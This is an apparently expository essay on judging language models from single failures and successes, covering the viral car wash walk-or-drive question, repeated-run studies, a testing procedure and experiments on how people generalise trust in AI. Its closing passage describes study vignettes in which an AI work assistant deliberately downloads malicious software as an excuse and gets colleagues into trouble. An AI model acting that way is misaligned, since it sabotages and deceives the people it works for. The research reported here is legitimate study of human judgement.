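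A language model can fail a task for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), the failure to count the R's in "strawberry" is closer to a limit of perception than of thought, and it supports no strong conclusion about the model's cognitive capacities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can't answer in the format required by a false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. The model may still show that understanding in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the people get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither.

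Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that performance can overstate or understate competence. A student can perform well by cheating, or perform badly from panic despite being competent. They find that researchers almost always use the distinction between performance and competence to discount the successes of language models and hardly ever to discount their failures. They suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid treating models as if they were people, but think it replaces one bias with another.

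The argument becomes a problem when it excuses every failure. If a bad prompt could always be responsible, no failure could count against an ability, and the claim that a model has the ability would predict nothing. In Firestone's examples, researchers avoid this by removing the suspected constraint and testing again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers brought up a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with human parents and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

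Spelling a word out before counting its letters is the same kind of test, because it removes the obstacle of tokens. GPT-Live failed it with "seventeen", so its problem on that occasion went beyond access to the letters. Datta's team, however, found correct counts inside small models that then answered wrongly, which is a very literal case of hidden competence.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis did a similar check on GPT-3, with a prompt that let it answer "I don't know" or dismiss a nonsensical question with "Yo be real". He reported every example he ran with that prompt and said none was cherry-picked. GPT-3 answered "I don't know" to many quite easy questions and sometimes dismissed sensible ones. When he reran some of the questions with another user's prompt, which didn't offer "I don't know" as an answer, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously declined, so it still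 failed but in a different way. GPT-3 is now very old, but Davis's procedure is still better than that of most people who post failures.

Even a real ability may not be very useful. Suppose a model gets something right on 5% of runs. If a computer can check each answer, as Lean checks proofs, the user gets a correct result after 20 runs on average. If nobody can easily check the answers, the user gets nineteen wrong answers for every right one and can't tell them apart. An ability that rarely shows up is therefore valuable in mathematics but of little use to a lawyer who needs a real precedent.

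### Does an easy failure discredit a hard success?

Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same pairs of examples. They argue that a system that fails an easy problem can't have understood an advanced one it solved. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known defender of this view. In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Marcus grants that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but sees "no reason whatsoever" to think that the underlying problem had gone away. In his reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he accepts that Alexander's argument is true as far as it goes. On Marcus's view, a corrected example is therefore weak evidence of understanding, just as a selected failure is weak evidence of a failure rate.

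An AI system can certainly succeed without having the ability its success seems to show. Melanie Mitchell gives two examples in The Yale Review. A 2018 paper described a neural network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the pictures of malignant lesions it had trained on. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that it had already seen the earlier problems.

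*Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the example of Maha, who finds her way through a city by following a rule about turning right. She reaches her destination, but she gets lost if someone blocks one of the turns or puts her in a different city. An observer can't tell from her arrival alone whether she knows the city or only the rule, but can find out by blocking a turn. Researchers test language models in a similar way when they add an irrelevant remark about small kiwis to a school problem or change one detail of a famous riddle.

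The sceptic's argument is strongest when it uses altered versions of the same problem. Someone who understands how to add up the kiwis should hardly ever subtract the small ones, so a model that does so probably relied on something other than that understanding. But a sceptic can still try many altered problems and show only the worst result. The best evidence therefore comes from studies that test a whole set of variants, as the Apple team did, rather than from single screenshots.

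The argument that an easy failure shows a hard success was fake is much weaker when the two tasks are unrelated. A proof that passes Lean's checks is correct even if its author spells badly. Memory can't explain a solution to Erdős problem 1 if nobody had solved it before. Mitchell's conclusion is more careful than the popular version of the argument. She argues that unhumanlike errors show that whatever internal models these systems have "are not like ours". This implies that a hard success doesn't guarantee competence at easier tasks that a person with the same skill could do, but not that the hard success was fake.

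How much a failure matters also depends on the question. According to *Representation in large language models*, failure on some datasets is much more significant when the test is meant to measure general language understanding than when the question is narrower. The kiwi errors are important evidence about whether a model understands arithmetic as people do, but someone who wants a proof of a particular theorem can judge the proof by reading it.

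Alan Turing made part of this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered an objection based on mathematical results, including Gödel's theorem and his own work, which imply that any given digital computer must answer some questions wrongly or not at all. A critic who asks a machine such a question and gets a wrong answer may feel superior. Turing accepted that the feeling is genuine but gave it little weight, because people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased about a machine's mistakes. He added that the critic is superior only to "the one machine over which we have scored our petty triumph", and other machines may answer the question correctly.

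Turing's second point applies well to viral failures, as Woolf's "blueberry" test showed. But he was asking whether machines in general could think, and a customer who depends on one product isn't helped by another's success. His first point also needs care. People and machines both make mistakes, but people's mistakes are familiar, and colleagues know roughly where to expect them.

Turing did not think that a good answer settled the matter either. Later in the paper he describes the oral exams teachers use to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his invented example, an examiner asks a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests "a spring day" instead, and the machine replies that this wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine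 objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that a critic who heard satisfactory and sustained answers like these would stop calling the machine an easy contrivance. The examiner learns more from the follow-up questions than from the sonnet, because the machine's builder couldn't have chosen the answers to them in advance.

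## The car wash question, measured

On 15 February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. The post spread widely, and a Hacker News thread about it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

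The post proves only that four products each gave a silly answer at least once. Within months, several people had measured how often models make this mistake, which models make it, and how many humans make it too. Viral failures rarely get this kind of follow-up.

### One run and ten runs

Four days after the post, the AI company Opper published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Wunderlich sent the question to each model with default settings and no other instructions. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". He then ran every model ten more times.

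| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 1 to 8 | 15 | GPT-5 (7), Kimi K2.5 (5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) |
| 0 | 33 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, every Llama and Mistral model |

Over the 530 repeated runs, the models were right 106 times, or 20%, which is close to the 21% of models that passed the single run. One run per model was therefore enough to estimate the average, but not to judge a particular model. Of the 11 models that passed the single run, five were right in all ten later runs and one, Perplexity's Sonar, was right in none. GLM-4.7 failed the single run but was right in six of the ten repeated runs.

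Sonar's first answer, to drive, was right by luck. It argued that driving 50 metres pollutes less than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs it made much the same argument but concluded "walk". Many of the wrong answers are just as odd. In the raw data that Opper published, Claude 3.7 Sonnet once advised the user to walk there and "then drive your newly cleaned car home".

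A model that is right 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten runs can't establish Wunderlich's claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. Settings also matter. A commenter on Hacker News reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both answered "drive" when set to a medium level of reasoning, though each had scored zero with Opper's defaults. The same commenter reported that GPT-5.2 answered "walk" even at a high level.

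Opper sells software for running AI models, and the article ends by recommending "context engineering", which means supplying a model with relevant examples and background. Opper's products do this, which is a reason to be more careful with Wunderlich's warnings about AI in business than with his counts, which anyone can check against the raw data. Kévin's four screenshots were a selected example, but the counts support the original post, since about four out of five answers to his question in February 2026 were wrong.

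### How many people say "drive"?

Many people objected that humans would fail the question too, so Opper asked Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, to put it to 10,000 people with the same two buttons. Of these, 71.5% chose "Drive". Wunderlich says this beats 48 of the 53 models, but his own results show it beats 46, because five models scored ten out of ten and two scored eight.

He also says that GPT-5, with seven out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. But GPT-5's score measures how often one model got the same question right over repeated tries, whereas the 71.5% is the share of people who chose "drive" when asked once. Someone who has noticed that the car must be at the car wash will probably choose "drive" every time.

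It is also uncertain how carefully those 10,000 people read the question. According to a commenter on Hacker News, Rapidata shows its surveys inside mobile apps to users who choose them instead of watching an advertisement, and it doesn't reward correct answers. The commenter added that responses to cookie pop-ups also tend to split about 70 to 30. If 57% of the respondents had tapped a button at random and everyone else had answered correctly, 71.5% of the answers would have been correct. There is no evidence that this happened, but people answering in a hurry provide a low baseline.

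Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *The Model Says Walk*. Their 22 trained raters, paid $35 an hour, chose the right action 96.5% of the time on 100 everyday questions with a similar hidden requirement. The researchers acknowledge that this is somewhat too high, because they kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed. People's accuracy on questions like the car wash one probably lies between the two figures, and closer to the higher one when they are paying attention.

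### The same question inside different prompts

Some Hacker News commenters also argued that the question is ambiguous because it leaves out where the car is. Jo tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo develops InterviewMate, an app that coaches people during job interviews, and noticed that it answered "drive" when the ordinary chatbots recommended walking. To find out why, Jo added parts of the app's instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 metres.

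| Added to the question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role, and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| The role, and a reasoning framework | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the framework and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, and background on why the car needs washing | 20 of 20 |

According to the facts provided, the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway. This removed the ambiguity, but the model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs, so ambiguity can explain only a small part of its failures.

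The framework, called STAR, had the model write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The model described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Jo thinks that writing down the goal first, like spelling out a word before counting its letters, makes the model consider the hidden requirement before it reaches a conclusion. It's also possible that the model wrote a task about the car on the runs where it was already going to answer correctly.

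A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested whether such a result holds in a longer prompt. With the same ten-line prompt containing the framework, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 20 of 20 runs, and then in 100 of 100. Jo next put the question through InterviewMate's real instructions, which also contained the framework but had grown to more than 60 lines. The model was then right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

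Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply the model first recommended walking, worked through the framework, noticed that the car had to be there, and then recommended driving. This makes the explanation plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing the suspect instructions one at a time. Jo also didn't run the bare question on Sonnet 4.6 in the follow-up, so it can't show how much the framework helped that model. Jo withdrew the first paper's suggestion that the experiments had explained InterviewMate's success, because the experimental prompts had never matched the app's.

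Anyone who used Sonnet 4.6 with the short prompt would have truthfully reported that it always passes, and anyone who used it through InterviewMate could have truthfully reported that it always fails.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also answer "drive" without having thought about the car, if it tends to recommend driving anyway. Li and colleagues tested for this with pairs of questions. One asks about going to the car wash to wash the car, and the other about going there to buy a gift card. The right answer to the second is to walk. They score a model by its selectivity,

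S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often it chooses the more demanding action, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that action when the requirement is gone. A model that always says "drive" gets every car wash question right but has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0.

They wrote 100 such pairs about everyday situations, changing as little as one word between the two versions, and ran ten models seven times on each question. These are the results for four of the models and for the human raters:

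| | Demanding action when required (p_A) | Demanding action when not required (p_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 18% of cases it applied one that wasn't there. Its perfect score in Wunderlich's test may therefore partly reflect a general preference for the cautious option. That can't be the whole explanation, because it chose the easier action in the other 82%.

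Most models did well on hidden requirements in general but worse when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. The models chose correctly 73% of the time on these questions, compared with at least 92% for the other kinds. On average, they recommended driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open models favoured the word "walk" over "drive" as the car wash moved from 10 metres to 100 kilometres away. The distance would make no difference to a model that took into account that the car must be there. In all seven, the preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount at every distance. Six of the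 models switched to "drive" between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive" for the car wash at every distance, but it only weakly preferred walking to the coffee shop even when it was 10 metres away. The model looks like the best of its group in this test but one of the worst in Wunderlich's, where it was right in only one run out of ten. The two tests used different wordings and distances, and Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two words without letting the model write out any reasoning.

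### Questions built to catch models

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this kind of mistake salience bias. They argue that a prominent detail such as "50 metres" leads a model to calculate and compare, and to overlook a condition the task depends on. They built a set of 1,145 requests that are impossible for an ordinary reason and full of irrelevant figures. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it points out the problem and declines to make a plan.

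Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, with a pass rate of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the requests, and eight models were below 30%. These figures look far worse than those of Li and colleagues, mainly because Wu and colleagues tried out candidate requests on strong models and kept those that produced failures. They state that the set exposes weaknesses and doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The task is also harder, since the model has to refuse a request without being offered a second option. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of Li and colleagues' ten models but came tenth of 12 here, with 14.4%. The paper uses the car wash question only as an illustration and gives no pass rate for it.

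Two findings support the explanation. Models passed less often as the number of irrelevant figures rose. And when the researchers asked four of the models again about the underlying fact, without the surrounding story, the models answered correctly in over 90% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it. However, they retested only cases in which a model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, so the result doesn't show what the models knew when they didn't mention the problem.

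Wu and colleagues raised the pass rate of both models they tried with a short instruction to check first whether the task is feasible. Since every request in the set is impossible, a model that simply rejected more requests of every kind would also improve. Li and colleagues found a small effect of this sort in GPT-5.4. When they told it to list the necessary conditions first, its score on questions with a real requirement hardly changed, but it applied requirements that weren't there about five percentage points more often.

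### Karpathy's answer and Opper's

Karpathy used the car wash question to illustrate jagged intelligence at AI Ascent, an event the venture capital firm Sequoia held on 20 April 2026 (Sequoia, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). Dubach quotes him marvelling that Claude Opus 4.7 can restructure a huge program and yet "tells me to walk to this car wash". Two months earlier, Wunderlich had found that its predecessor, Opus 4.6, answered the question correctly ten times out of ten.

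A newer version isn't always better at a given question. GPT-5 was right in seven of Wunderlich's ten runs, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. But Opus 4.7 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on the most similar part of Wu and colleagues' test, so there is no other sign that it had got worse.

Chance is another possible explanation. A user on Hacker News (2026) got "drive" from Opus 4.6, then "walk" in a private window, and then "drive" twice in later tests. A model that fails 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row, so ten passes don't rule out an occasional "walk".

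The setting that controls whether the model reasons before answering may matter most. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks asked the ordinary chat products a version of the question in which the car wash is 100 feet away. By early May, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had answered "drive" when they could decide for themselves how much to reason. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in exactly the same words. With reasoning on, all of them except GPT-5.4 passed. Chorrocks confirmed the identical answers with a retest on a fresh account, but normally asks only once per system and setting in each round of tests.

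In the words Dubach quotes, Karpathy didn't mention his settings or how often he had asked, and he may have been recalling an earlier answer. Asking each version of Opus the question 100 times with reasoning on and 100 times with it off would take 400 short requests and would probably settle the matter.

There is little evidence about later models. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a page from a tool that puts one question to several models, Claude Opus 4.8 chose "drive" and GPT-5.5 chose "walk". Each made the same choice in a second session that Opper published, where another model chose to drive because that would avoid walking "with a potentially wet car". Each result is a single answer, and none of the tests included GPT-6 Astra.

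### Testing any example

The car wash studies suggest a procedure that anyone can follow with a screenshot or a demo.

1. Write down the model, the product, the date, the reasoning setting, the exact wording and any instructions that come before it. Without these, nobody can tell whether two conflicting reports are about the same thing.

2. Decide in advance what counts as a right answer, and read some of the replies. Jo's first scoring program only looked for the words "walk" and "drive", and since most replies discussed both, it gave every version of the prompt a score of 0%. Chorrocks divides correct answers into three grades by how concise they are and emphasises that only 20% of runs got the top one, but 55 of the 89 runs ended with the right answer.

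3. Repeat the question in fresh conversations. The Carwash Test's *Methodology*, which describes how chorrocks works, defends asking once on the grounds that most automated systems use the model's first answer. That is a good reason not to ask "are you sure?", but one can collect a hundred first answers by starting a hundred conversations.

4. Vary the wording and the details that shouldn't matter, such as the distance. Include at least one version in which the right answer is the opposite, like the gift card.

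5. Try other models, including older and newer ones from the same company, before saying anything about AI in general.

6. Put the question to people in the same format, and find out whether they were paying attention. If a third of careful readers also get it wrong, the question may be at fault.

How many repeats are enough depends on the claim. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ, the chance that a model with failure rate f passes n runs in a row, equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

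| Runs, all correct | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

The same figures apply in reverse to a model that has failed every time, so Jo's 0 out of 20 for the bare question is compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. These figures all assume that the runs are independent and that the company doesn't change the model in the meantime. DeepSeek's R1 model got the question wrong for chorrocks in April and right in May, after an update.

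The procedure is cheap for a one-line question, but a single attempt at a demo task may cost hundreds of dollars, as some of Epoch's attempts at the Erdős problems did. Even then, a few repeats and one or two altered versions of the task are far more informative than showing the same recording again.

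## How people generalise from one success or failure

Most people form an opinion of a chatbot from one answer, without repeating the question, so their opinion depends on how they generalise from it. Several teams have run experiments on this, but their results conflict on whether a mistake on an easy task damages people's trust more than a mistake on a hard one. That question is important for understanding the effect of viral failures.

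### Judging an AI like a pupil

Teachers learn the most about a pupil's ability from mistakes on easy problems and correct answers on hard ones. Suppose a strong pupil solves 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 50% and 10%. The weak pupil is five times as likely as the strong one to get an easy problem wrong, but only 1.8 times as likely to get a hard one wrong. The strong pupil is five times as likely to solve a hard problem, but only 1.8 times as likely to solve an easy one.

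Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of judging the Ability Model. It assumes that each person has a single level of ability and that everyone finds the same problems hard, which is roughly true of people taking a school test. Human projection means judging an AI in the same way. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as

perceived difficulty = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

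where λ is the degree of projection. At λ = 1, people assume that the AI finds hard exactly what they find hard.

To test this, they collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. It missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

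The researchers then paid 911 people small bonuses for accurately predicting ChatGPT's results, and 222 others for predicting those of a randomly chosen person. Participants tried each problem themselves first. Those predicting ChatGPT's results expected it to solve around 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

Next, each participant saw ChatGPT's result on one other problem, either very easy or very hard for humans, and revised a prediction about a hard one. Estimates of ChatGPT rose more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one, and fell more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one. The estimated difference was about 13 percentage points for successes and about 5 for failures. Per point of difference in human difficulty, the effect was about twice as large after a success as after a failure.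 This suggests that enthusiasts impressed by a proof are at least as prone to projection as sceptics who mock a spelling mistake.

The participants' reasoning was understandable, because they had no way of knowing that ChatGPT's results were unrelated to how hard the tasks were for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people fall back on what they know about other people because predicting an AI is so hard. The experiment shows how people reason when they have little other information. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the experiment doesn't show how closely the performance of today's models follows human difficulty.

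### All or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people drop the assumption after seeing many results. They had 117 new participants decide 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and showed them each time whether their choice succeeded. People got 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems right, while the AI got 66% of each. At the end, each participant chose who should handle ten more problems of each kind. Giving the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI yields 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving them all to the AI.

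Someone who projects fully can't choose that mixture, because they reason that if the AI beats people on hard problems, it has more ability and must beat them on easy problems too. The researchers tried to weaken projection by changing how the AI looked. Half the participants saw "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and text that appeared as if typed, and the other half saw a "black box". With Morgan, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% chose the best mixture, compared with 15% and 73% with the black box.

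These groups are small. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced all-AI choices but didn't make the best choice more common. That improvement appeared only after the researchers told participants which problems were grade-school level and which were high-school level. The result is still relevant to Husk's clips, because a friendly voice that chats and apologises invites comparison with a person, and a person who can hold that conversation can count the E's in "seventeen".

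### Two equally useless answers

The same researchers also tested projection with Dewey, a real chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to the closest one on a prepared list and returns that question's answer, which people have already checked. Its answers are therefore sound, but sometimes they answer a different question. If a parent asks for the best brand of car seat, Dewey might explain whether to fit the seat in the front or the back of the car, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

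Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations in which users had asked Dewey the same thing and received answers that parents rated as equally useless, although one answer in each pair looked much more like a human misunderstanding. They recruited 905 current or expecting parents through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Everyone saw three useful answers and then two useless ones, with one group seeing the more reasonable mistakes and the other the stranger ones.

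Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. At the end they could choose a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles. Among those who had seen strange mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the second.

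The difference in links is solid evidence that strangeness puts people off. The difference in later use is only about 6 people against 15, and is barely significant. It is also clearer that the parents reacted than that they reasoned badly. Confusing car seats with baby food would suggest a serious lack of attention in a person. Dewey does it because its matching program measures the similarity of texts differently from the way we judge it, and most of its answers are very useful. But a parent who sees only five answers doesn't know this.

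### Which examples change people's minds

A mistake about car seats falls within Dewey's own job. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked how far people generalise from one task to quite different ones. They collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry, literature and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and then gave a new estimate.

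For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates didn't change. To get enough changes to study, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to pick out pairs likely to change people's minds, and used more of those. The collected judgements therefore contain many more changes of mind than judgements on random pairs would.

BERT learned fairly sensible patterns. People who see a model get a question about a television sitcom right probably won't change their view of its arithmetic, while a wrong answer in chemistry will probably lower their expectations about metabolism. Over 10,000 random pairs, BERT gave an average probability of 46% that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate, and 32% that a right one would. For example, a wrong answer to a simple question about colour would affect expectations about difficult chemistry much more than a right one would. The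 school mathematics experiment showed the same asymmetry, but the evidence here is BERT's predictions and a handful of examples.

People usually generalise from a single miscount to tasks that seem related, rather than to everything. But tasks that seem related to a person may not be related for a model. In one of the survey's examples, Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out where one player stood after a football team had changed positions. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

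Vafa and colleagues explain how this could make a better model worse to use. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Users of the first model would soon learn to give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. Users who saw the second solve multivariable calculus would trust it with all mathematics. If they asked it equally often about all three subjects, it would be wrong a third of the time, even though it can do everything the first model can.

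To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored each one on how well people's expectations matched its answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the confidence that BERT predicts a person would have. The weight α sets how much low confidence in a wrong answer counts. A user with α = 1 relies on the model when at least 50% sure that it is right, and a user with α = 99 relies on it only when at least 99% sure. The scores below are averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

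| Model | User who needs to be 50% sure | User who needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models tested for the relaxed user and worst for the cautious one, where it was 0.013 behind the best model. The scores depend on BERT's predictions of people's beliefs and on a sample of 500 question pairs, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier. The result supports the argument that a more capable model can lead people to trust it in the wrong places, but the effect was small.

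### A test in which easy mistakes did no extra harm

If people judge mistakes on simple jobs more harshly, a tool that makes them should lose users faster than one that fails equally often on complex jobs. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with preregistered hypotheses. Each participant watched an AI tool turn ten written requests into diagrams and saw one, three or five errors. Half saw the errors in the simplest diagrams and half in the most complex.

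Participants then bid to use the tool, knowing they would earn 50 cents for each correct diagram. They paid only if their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought using the tool was worth. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones. The researchers had predicted lower bids after errors on easy diagrams, but the difference was not statistically significant.

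The finding seems to contradict the parenting and mathematics experiments, but several things could explain it.

One limitation is that bids are a blunt measure. If participants expected the tool to work as well for them as in the demonstration, it was worth 45 cents to them with one error in ten and 25 cents with five. Bids fell by only 6 cents. When bids respond so little to a fivefold increase in errors, a subtler effect of which tasks failed would be hard to detect. The result is compatible with no effect, or with one of up to about three cents, which is as much as two additional errors lowered bids. When Anthis and colleagues instead asked people how useful they expected AI to be, errors on easy tasks lowered their answers slightly more than errors on hard ones.

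The order of the errors may also have helped. The diagrams ran from simple to complex or the reverse, so anyone could see which kind the tool got wrong. The researchers suggest that people mind an unhumanlike tool less if they can tell where it will fail, as they can with a calculator, which is superhuman at sums but can do nothing else. They propose repeating the experiment with errors that follow no visible pattern. Parents in the Dewey experiment saw two odd answers that formed no pattern.

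Another reason, which is consistent with projection, is that everyone saw the same ten diagrams, so those who saw the tool fail on the simple ones also saw it succeed on the complex ones. In the example of the two pupils, a mistake on an easy question favours the weak pupil by 5 to 1 and a correct answer to a hard question favours the strong one by 5 to 1, so together they cancel. A mistake on a hard question and a correct answer to an easy one also cancel, at 1.8 to 1 each. In the simplest versions of the Ability Model, only the number of correct answers affects the estimate of ability, so people who projected fully would form the same overall opinion in both groups. In other versions the results wouldn't cancel exactly, but the two groups' opinions would still be closer than after a single result.

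This matters because people rarely see examples in balanced sets. A viewer who meets the "seventeen" clip in a feed sees one easy failure, and a reader of a headline about Erdős sees one hard success. Both are more like the participants who saw a single answer from ChatGPT, for whom difficulty did make a difference. Together, the three experiments may suggest that seeing an isolated example encourages projection, while seeing a fair sample of good and bad results largely prevents it.

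It is less clear whether familiarity with AI also protects people from misjudging it. In the diagram study, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, whereas moderate and heavy consumers didn't, though Anthis and colleagues found this only in an exploratory analysis. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, studied a different kind of projection. Their participants made economic choices, for instance between a safe reward and a risky one, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each person also tended to expect the AI to choose as they had. Experienced users predicted no more accurately than others. If familiarity did help with the diagrams, it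 may have helped less here because economic choices have no right answer to learn from.

### From one job to the next, and from one AI to all

In the experiments so far, people mostly judged an AI on the kind of work they had just watched it do. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three unrelated jobs. It was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per job, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

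People who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one job rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, before seeing it do anything there. A user whose rating drops by 30 points after a run of spelling mistakes would therefore rate the assistant 9 to 12 points lower at the start of a translation job. Within each job, people's ratings moved in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes.

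Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational person would completely reset their expectations of an AI when it moves to a new job. That seems too strict for real assistants, since a maker who was careless with one part of a product may have been careless with the rest. But an uneven system's performance on one job is weaker evidence about the next than a person's would be, and in this experiment the researchers had set the three accuracy levels separately.

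Generalising from one AI to AI in general is a larger jump. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested this in *The AI Double Standard* with stories about an assistant at work who deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and gets colleagues into trouble. In other versions, the assistant downloads ordinary software and nothing happens. Some participants read that the assistant was a chatbot, others that it was a person.

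In a first study of about 720 people, the sabotage lowered opinions of the whole group, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. Ratings of how likely the group was to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 2.7 to 3.9 for chatbot assistants and from 2.7 to 3.5 for human assistants, and the difference between these increases wasn't statistically significant. In a second study of 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants judged AIs and humans in general. The sabotage still lowered opinions of AIs, but no longer of humans.

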